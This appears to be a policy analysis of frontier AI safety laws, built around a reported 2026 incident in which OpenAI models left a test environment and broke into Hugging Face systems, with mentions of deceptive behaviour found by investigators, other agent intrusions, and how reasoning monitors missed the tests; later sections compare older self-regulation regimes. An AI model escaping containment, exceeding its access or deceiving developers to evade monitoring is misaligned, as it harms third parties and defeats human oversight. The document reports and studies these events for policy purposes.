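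A companion bill from Josh Becker, Senate Bill 27, would regulate budgets and schedules directly. According to Mowshowitz, it would require developers to spend a minimum amount on safety and security, limit the share of computing power they devote to AI research and development, and make them wait before using new models for that work. He endorses this bill too, but says he would not have a year earlier, and he expects very good objections to its main provisions.

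A minimum safety budget would come closer than anything in SB 53 to a rule against letting product work crowd out safety work. If a developer with a research budget of $5 billion had to spend 10% of it on safety, a manager could not move that $500 million to a product launch without breaking the law. But the developer would have good reason to count already planned spending as safety spending, such as ordinary account security or content filters that its customers demand. It could spend the full $500 million and still give its testers only three days before a release, so the law would also need to set a minimum testing period.

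## OpenAI's July 2026 security incident and the changes that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and gained unauthorised access to systems at the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Over the next two months, OpenAI paused some of its training, extended its monitoring to internal tests and called for binding national safety rules. No regulator is known to have ordered any of these steps. This may mean that accidents and bad publicity change what AI companies do more than the law does.

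### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". The law, as reproduced by AGORA, defines four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
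- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

There are no reports that anyone was hurt or that the damage came near SB 53's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, so the first three don't apply. The fourth is less clear. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exception covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, says outside investigators found deceptive behaviour. The stronger reason for not reporting is that the fourth applies only if the deception also shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency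 Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold".

Legislators had considered a wider duty. According to the California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. The same amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. In September he told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right about the veto. A yearly audit could have missed this problem, which went from the first warning signs to an attack on another company in about two months.

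SB 53 applies in part to unreleased models. Large developers must report to the state, normally every three months, with a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI's mentioned any early signs of trouble. The framework that SB 53 makes binding on OpenAI covers internal models only "in some cases".

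### Did OpenAI have to report to the EU?

The AI Act has a broader reporting duty. Under Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Lawyers who believe the Act doesn't cover testing would disagree that the incident was reportable.

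If the duty did apply, the Code of Practice gave OpenAI five days to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI identified the link between its models and the attack on 20 July, so the report would have been due by 25 July, about a week before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July. Neither those talks nor the documents OpenAI later supplied voluntarily amount to a formal report, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed one.

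More is known about two other incidents. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it, and that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require one. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that OpenAI did report its agents' takeover of a dormant German wiki in the spring. A Commission spokesman said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned, but he would not say when OpenAI sent this one. If OpenAI filed it only after Reuters exposed the incident in September, publicity probably did more than the law to produce the report.

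### What OpenAI did next

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's step | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Disclosed its models' involvement and tightened research controls | The incident, which Hugging Face had already made public |
| 18 August | Announced a training pause and wider monitoring | The incident, followed by concern about Astra |
| By 22 August | Asked California to strengthen SB 53 | The incident and expected legislation |
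| 26 August | Published a technical report and described new rules for stopping tests | The incident and public demands for details |
| 9 September | Called for binding national rules | Expected legislation |
| 9 September | Announced a new director for its nonprofit's board | An agreement with California's attorney general, and the incident |
| 28 September | Published guidelines on safety cases before training continues | The incident |

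Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, five days before OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible for the incident. OpenAI said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", a rare case of a company publicly putting safety ahead of its schedule.

OpenAI took a larger step when it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the incident and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking ability. OpenAI halted its riskiest research work immediately after the incident but did not reach its conclusion about Astra until 7 August. The incident therefore better explains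 the first halt, while the concern about Astra helps explain why some restrictions lasted.

OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework may also have contributed. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI promises in the framework to stop further development once a model reaches critical capability. That promise is missing from the document OpenAI uses to comply with SB 53. OpenAI had also said it would update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so when it classified Astra as critical. The coalition concludes that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it should have defined in advance.

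The new monitoring is the clearest change in practice. Before July, automated monitors read the written reasoning of models in many training runs but not in the tests that led to the incident. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. The company now requires them whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

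OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A company that only wanted to look compliant could have written a policy for much less. But most of the evidence for the change comes from OpenAI, and no outsider has published how often staff paused a run or what they found.

Customers probably had little to do with these changes, since the incident did not affect their data or OpenAI's products. They may have influenced the protections those products already had. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, its models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had left these protections out of its own tests, partly because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability.

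The EU may have had some influence. When OpenAI disclosed the incident, it knew that within two weeks the AI Office would be able to fine it. But no European rule specified the new monitors, and The Next Web reported that the unit responsible for enforcement had a staff of 36. The possibility of questions from EU regulators could have made OpenAI act faster or record its work more carefully without determining which safeguards it chose.

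The guidelines of 28 September concern safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured arguments that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting. Writing one before training continues could expose a gap like the one in July. If the argument depends on monitors catching dangerous behaviour, a reviewer can ask whether they are running on every internal test. At OpenAI in early July, they were not. The incident is the most likely reason for the guidelines because they deal with training, whereas the EU's Code leaves its full risk assessment until release. But if the team that wants to resume training also decides whether the argument is good enough, it may write a safety case without delaying anything.

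### Why OpenAI called for binding rules

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), published on 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. He also endorsed four California bills, which cover independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

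Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) presented this as a reversal. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, and Lehane acknowledged that the company had not previously endorsed some of the four bills. He also said OpenAI had supported SB 53, but Constantin says the company opposed it. The endorsements required little of OpenAI because all four bills had already passed the legislature, so the company was not accepting stricter terms in a negotiation.

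Expected legislation seems the best explanation. Lehane wrote that serious proposals were taking shape in Congress, and a company that supports a law early has more chance to influence it. OpenAI had also slowed its own training and taken on the cost of monitoring, so it would benefit competitively if rivals had to do the same. Lehane wanted the rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced developers, which would include those rivals. These motives don't make the proposals bad, and the incident probably made both OpenAI and legislators take them more seriously. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported on 18 September that the governor was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

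One of OpenAI's proposals would partly close the gap in SB 53 by requiring developers to notify any organisation whose protected systems their models broke into during development or testing, whether or not anyone was hurt. Hugging Face would have learned nothing new from such a notice, because it found the intrusion before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. But a notice could help a smaller organisation that had not detected a break-in.

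### A new director and an agreement with the state

Also on 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems behave as intended, from 2017 to 2021, and had since advised the US government on testing frontier models. OpenAI already had a legal reason to fill such a seat, so the appointment may not have been a response to the incident, although the timing suggests it was.

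In October 2025, California's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring if OpenAI met certain conditions. The nonprofit would keep control of the company, but almost all the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) therefore required that, within a year, at least one more "current" director serve only on the nonprofit's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, was the only director who did so at the time.

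The condition does not mention independence or expertise in safety. Read strictly, "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, and Christiano was not. Delaware's version is easier to apply. It requires at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Christiano's appointment meets that condition because he attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer.

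The agreements explain why OpenAI needed another nonprofit-only director by late October, but not why it chose a specialist in AI risk. The two directors it added in July, who joined both boards, were banking and finance executives. The incident is a plausible reason for choosing someone with Christiano's background. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site, describes the appointment as a public relations move, and Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports criticism that AI companies hire former officials to influence regulation. Even if OpenAI had such motives, Christiano might still challenge its decisions.

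Christiano's seat on the Safety and Security Committee may matter more than his vote on the full board. Under the California agreement, the committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Directors must also disregard shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. These conditions address crowding out more directly than anything in SB 53.

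Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Not For Private Gain quotes court testimony in which Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for information had delayed others. But the committee has had this authority since September 2024, so the agreement protected an existing arrangement. The committee's part-time directors can stop a dangerous test only if they hear about it, and the coalition found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff or that anyone told it about the warning signs before July.

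### Can companies learn from accidents without a law?

The summer's events support this idea. A year of EU duties and six months of SB 53 had not led OpenAI to monitor all its riskiest internal tests, but the incident did within weeks. An accident also shows engineers which safeguard failed, in more detail than legislators could have specified beforehand.

But OpenAI had earlier warnings and did not learn enough from them. In late May, an internal team noticed models getting internet access they were not allowed to have. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing within days. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not know the significance of what the other team had seen.

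OpenAI made its largest changes only after its models had harmed another company and the harm had become public. It also understood the problem much better by then, so publicity may not have been the only reason for the changes. A law requiring developers to report near misses might have helped earlier. If the team had recognised the late-May observation as a near miss, a 15-day deadline would have required OpenAI to report it by mid-June, about a month before the attack. Someone at the company would have had to decide what the observation meant.

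Other developers also need to learn from the accident. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their own models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Helen Toner of CSET called for far more disclosure so that others could learn from the case (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI then published a long technical account and let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate. According to Mission Local, the investigators covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked. A regulator with legal powers would not have to accept those limits.

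OpenAI may also become less cautious over time. It had said it would resume its largest training run once it had better safeguards and evidence, so the restart on 28 August does not by itself show less caution. Its caution will be tested more when monitoring and products compete for computing power. Suppose monitoring costs $200 million a year and another incident would cost the company $2 billion. Monitoring pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of an incident by more than 10 percentage points. Managers might estimate the reduction at 20 points just after an incident but at 5 points after two years without one, and then cut the monitoring that had prevented incidents in those years. The calculation also leaves out harm to other people that the company does not have to pay for.

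OpenAI could make its new monitoring harder to abandon by including it in the framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow. OpenAI could still remove the monitoring later, but it would have to justify the change publicly.

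## Older laws that made companies manage their own risks

By December 2026, developers of the most capable models had worked under the AI Act's duties for sixteen months, and the largest had worked under SB 53 for eleven. That is too short to show whether safety work that starts under a new law continues once managers are used to the law. Factories, companies that hold personal data and employers that use hiring software have operated longer under laws that leave much of the risk management to them.

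### Factories that had to plan

Fourteen American states passed laws, mostly around 1990, that made factories plan how to release less toxic waste. A factory had to trace where chemicals entered and left its production process, look for ways to use or waste less of them, and set goals. In Massachusetts a licensed planner has to certify the plan, but the factory doesn't have to carry it out. Legislators expected many companies to find savings they had never looked for. According to Coglianese and Lazer's table, the law needs to enforce only planning in that situation.

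In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) tested this with records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants report their releases of toxic chemicals every year. She compared changes in releases at plants that had to plan with changes over the same years at plants in other states.

Suppose a plant in a state with a planning law cuts its releases from 100,000 pounds a year to 56,000, while similar plants elsewhere go from 100,000 to 80,000. The drop elsewhere is an estimate of how much new equipment, federal rules and the economy would have reduced releases anyway. The method attributes only the further drop from 80,000 to 56,000 pounds, or 30%, to the planning law. Because it compares each plant with its own past, lasting differences between plants, such as size or industry, don't distort the result.

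Bennear's estimate of the real effect was also about 30%. Plants that had to plan were more likely to report production changes that reduced waste at the source, so the plans seem to have changed how factories worked. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, a later study that used the different start dates of federal and state pollution-prevention programmes, also found lower reported releases.

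The effect in Bennear's study lasted only about six years after a state adopted its law. Plants may have run out of cheap improvements, or planners may have started copying the previous plan. Plants in other states may also have caught up, in which case the laws only sped up improvements that plants would have made anyway. A temporary effect can still be worth having. A 30% cut for six years at a plant that would have released 80,000 pounds a year prevents 144,000 pounds of releases.

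Bennear could not rule out every other cause. A state that passes a planning law may also tighten other environmental rules in the same years, and those rules could account for some of the 30%.

The plants also reported their own numbers. A plant has to report a chemical only if it handles more than a set amount, so a plant that drops just below the threshold disappears from the register as if it had stopped polluting. Bennear showed in later work on Massachusetts that this could explain a substantial part of the apparent decline in releases there. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, better monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can check the reports.

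Like these laws, SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice make a company study its own operations and choose its own controls. They are stricter in one respect, because a developer has to follow its framework, while a Massachusetts factory doesn't have to carry out its plan. But factories had a better reason to act on what they found. A plant saves money when it wastes less solvent, whereas a developer that adds a safeguard against a rare catastrophe usually spends more. Factories also didn't have to finish their plans in the weeks before a launch.

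The biggest difference from AI is that pollution can be measured in pounds. Bennear could also compare thousands of plants with and without the duty. Nobody has a comparable figure for the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe, and when a developer sells the same model everywhere, researchers have no unregulated group for comparison. Regulators could partly address the measurement problem by collecting standard counts, such as how many times per thousand test runs a model gains access it shouldn't have. Companies would have some incentive to count in their own favor, as factories did, and a low count of small failures might be weak evidence about the risk of a large one.

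### Privacy officers with influence

Around 2010 the United States had no general privacy law for business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, had for more than a decade brought privacy cases under its power to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. Critics called this system weak and incomplete. In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan agreed that this was largely true of the written law. To find out what companies did in practice, they interviewed nine chief privacy officers whom others in the profession had identified as leaders.

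The officers said that the vagueness of the law had strengthened their position. A company could not know in advance exactly what the FTC would consider unfair, so it needed someone senior, rather than a junior lawyer with a checklist, to judge how customers and the agency would react to a new product. The officers described their job as meeting consumers' expectations, which went well beyond what any statute required.

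They also credited state laws that required companies to tell people when their data was stolen. Such a notice brings bad press and angry customers whether or not a regulator acts. An officer asking for money could point to a competitor that had just had to send out a million letters.

Bamberger and Mulligan (2013), in *Privacy in Europe*, extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. They told the blog TeachPrivacy that they also interviewed regulators, as well as engineers and other staff at the same firms. Privacy officers had the most influence in Germany and the United States. In France and Spain, where the law set more specific tasks such as registering databases, their work centred more on completing those tasks. These findings don't fit the usual assumption that detailed rules make companies take compliance more seriously. However, the five countries differ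 in many other ways. German companies, for example, have to deal with strong works councils, which represent employees and can object to how an employer uses their data.

The main reason for caution about the American interviews is that the sample was made up of officers whom their peers admire, and such officers are likely to work at companies that already take privacy seriously. The interviews therefore show what a broad duty and an active regulator can achieve, but not how often they achieve it. The officers were also describing the importance of their own jobs, which they may have overstated.

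### How companies come to define compliance

Ari Waldman (2018) credited Bamberger and Mulligan with opening up the subject, but argued that a privacy officer's policies matter only if the engineers who design products treat privacy as a priority. The engineers he interviewed often thought of privacy narrowly, as encrypting data or giving users a notice to read.

For *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) interviewed privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance software, and watched demonstrations of the software. He concluded that "mere symbols of compliance are standing in for real privacy protections". His examples include training that has no effect on anyone's work and audits that mostly create a paper trail. A company can buy software that produces the required records even if no engineer reconsiders what data a product collects.

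He explained this with Lauren Edelman's theory about employers and anti-discrimination law, which Deng and colleagues also drew on. Personnel departments wrote policies, appointed officers and set up complaint procedures. Other employers copied these measures, and professional associations recommended them. By the time courts began to treat such procedures as evidence of fairness, employers had helped to define what the law required of them. Edelman called this *legal endogeneity*, because part of the law's meaning comes from inside the organisations it regulates.

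Edelman accepted that such procedures can have substance and that a complaint office can win real changes for employees, but she worried that courts stop asking whether it does. She and her colleagues tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment-discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999, and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures. Deference was most likely when the employee had little power and when the judge had to rule on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly.

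Waldman saw the same process in privacy, where some FTC settlements require a company's encryption to be consistent with "industry standards" and so let the industry decide what that means. SB 53 similarly requires a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and in frontier AI a handful of companies can form that consensus. Edelman's result about unobservable qualities also raises a concern for AI, because a court that has to decide whether a model was acceptably safe will find it much easier to check whether the developer had a framework, a risk officer and an outside evaluator.

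### Can both findings about privacy be true?

I think both accounts can be right, partly because the researchers spoke to different people. Suppose ten companies each appoint a senior privacy officer with a good budget, but the officer's work changes what engineers build at only three of them. A researcher who interviews the officers will hear about ten strong programmes, even if every officer is sincere, while one who interviews the engineers will hear about seven products that stayed the same. Waldman's *Industry Unbound* describes companies that have spent millions of dollars and hired thousands of privacy staff, and it even describes some engineers who have come to believe they must do better.

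Both accounts also centre on vague law. It makes a company anxious when the regulator might reject its interpretation, but lets the company choose the cheapest procedure when the regulator accepts whatever it is shown. On this reading, the accounts differ largely over how demanding the regulator is after the company has responded, and the same agency can be demanding in its early cases and later approve familiar paperwork as a matter of routine.

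Bamberger and Mulligan studied influence inside companies, and Waldman studied how people worked and what they thought the law meant, so neither set of interviews can show how well people's privacy was protected. Waldman's argument is also harder to support because calling a practice symbolic requires a standard of adequate protection, and privacy law rarely provides one. Researchers could test privacy protection better by following particular products through design and recording what data each one collected before and after the privacy review.

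Safety staff at frontier developers seem to be in much the same position as the privacy officers. They too depend on terms such as "appropriate" and on a regulator who might question them. But privacy failures are easier for outsiders to detect, because a researcher can download an app and watch which companies it sends data to. Testing a model's most dangerous abilities properly requires access that the developer controls.

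California's AI law, SB 53, also lacks a disclosure rule as broad as the breach-notice laws. A company that loses customers' personal data generally has to tell them, even without evidence that anyone has misused it. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that its models had broken into another company's systems. If the privacy officers were right about where their budgets came from, a wider duty to disclose failures might strengthen safety teams more than requiring another section in a framework.

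### Bias audits of hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, regulates AI directly. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates that it uses them. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

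The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's success rate by that of the most successful group. If a tool advances 60 of 100 white applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.7. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although it could face legal action under other laws.

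In late 2023, Wright and colleagues checked how many employers had posted anything (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They trained 155 Cornell University students to search as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then verified the students' findings and emailed employers to ask what the search had missed.

| Employers searched | Number | Posted a bias audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
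|---|---|---|---|
| Had jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Had no jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. These numbers suggest widespread noncompliance but aren't proof of it, because some employers may not have used such tools at all. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers emailed to applicants. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, and other parts of the job market may differ.

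A more basic problem is that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore rent identical software and only one will need an audit. An employer that says its recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight doesn't need one, and outsiders can't check whether that's true. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law.

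Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that threshold, and several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

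A rough calculation shows why a lawyer might advise an employer not to post a bad audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If posting the audit raised the chance of losing a $10 million discrimination case by ten percentage points, the expected cost would be $1 million, which is more than a year of fines even if the city were certain to impose the maximum.

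The law did change some behaviour. One employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good by making employers consider whether they need a tool. They add that nobody knows whether the recruiters who replace the software discriminate less.

### What the published audits left out

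For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of the Fortune 500. They could find a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year for a tool still in use.

In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the much lower 2023 figure, because an audit that covers each combination of sex and race can contain more than twenty ratios, and one low ratio puts it in the 53%.

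Missing data could hide further problems. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 applicants known to be Asian, and half of the applicants in the most successful group. The published ratio is 0.8. If another 50 applicants of unknown race were all Asian, the tool might have advanced none of them, for a rate of 40 out of 150, or all of them, for a rate of 90 out of 150. The true ratio could then be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and when they assumed the same mix of groups as among the other applicants, the share fell to 28%.

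Some audits had little to do with real hiring. The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and at least one auditor used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. An employer can also rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, even if it contributed little or none of that data. These employers had an audit to post, but a job seeker who read it would have learned almost nothing about how the employer's tool treated people like them.

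### How the city enforced the law

Enforcement relied mainly on complaints, and the city received two about hiring tools in the two years to June 2025, according to Hoodline (2026). Few rejected applicants know that software scored them, and those who suspect it have trouble complaining. Auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office called the city's information line to report a problem with a hiring tool, and 75% of their calls never reached the right department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

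The Comptroller's auditors also repeated the city's check of 32 companies with published audits. The city had found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 potential ones, including in the quality of the audits and the independence of the people who did them. City staff had not used their department's own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head at the time had told the city council that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and was taking an "education-first approach". After the Comptroller's report, the department accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look into why complaints were so rare or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations. It said there was no evidence of widespread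 non-compliance, but with only two complaints and a faulty check of 32 companies, it had little basis for saying so. Timko and Schmidt, who report this reply, work for a firm that sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, though their account of the Comptroller's findings largely matches DLA Piper's.

Local Law 144 shares some weaknesses with the frontier AI laws. SB 53 also relies on a company to publish an account of its own testing and does not require any particular result. A developer that publishes an alarming result may help someone sue it. Illinois will add auditors, but developers will hire them, as employers do in New York.

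The frontier laws avoid the worst problem, however, because a threshold based on computing power leaves a developer much less room to decide that it isn't covered. The regulator also knows which companies to watch, and there are only a handful. A developer has full access to the model it must assess, whereas an employer usually rents its tool from a vendor and may be unable to examine the model or its training data.

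Checking the content of a frontier developer's report is much harder than checking a bias audit, whose main calculation is a division that anyone can repeat. A reviewer of a frontier report has to judge whether the testers tried hard enough to make a model do something dangerous. Officials without the expertise to judge this would probably miss even more than New York's did, and the AI Office's enforcement unit is small.

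New York may soon provide a useful comparison of weaker and stronger enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division, and that automated decisions are among its priorities. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). If many more employers post audits over the next two years while the text of Local Law 144 stays the same, weak enforcement was probably a large part of the problem. If they instead tell the department that their recruiters never give the score the most weight, the city will have to change the definition.
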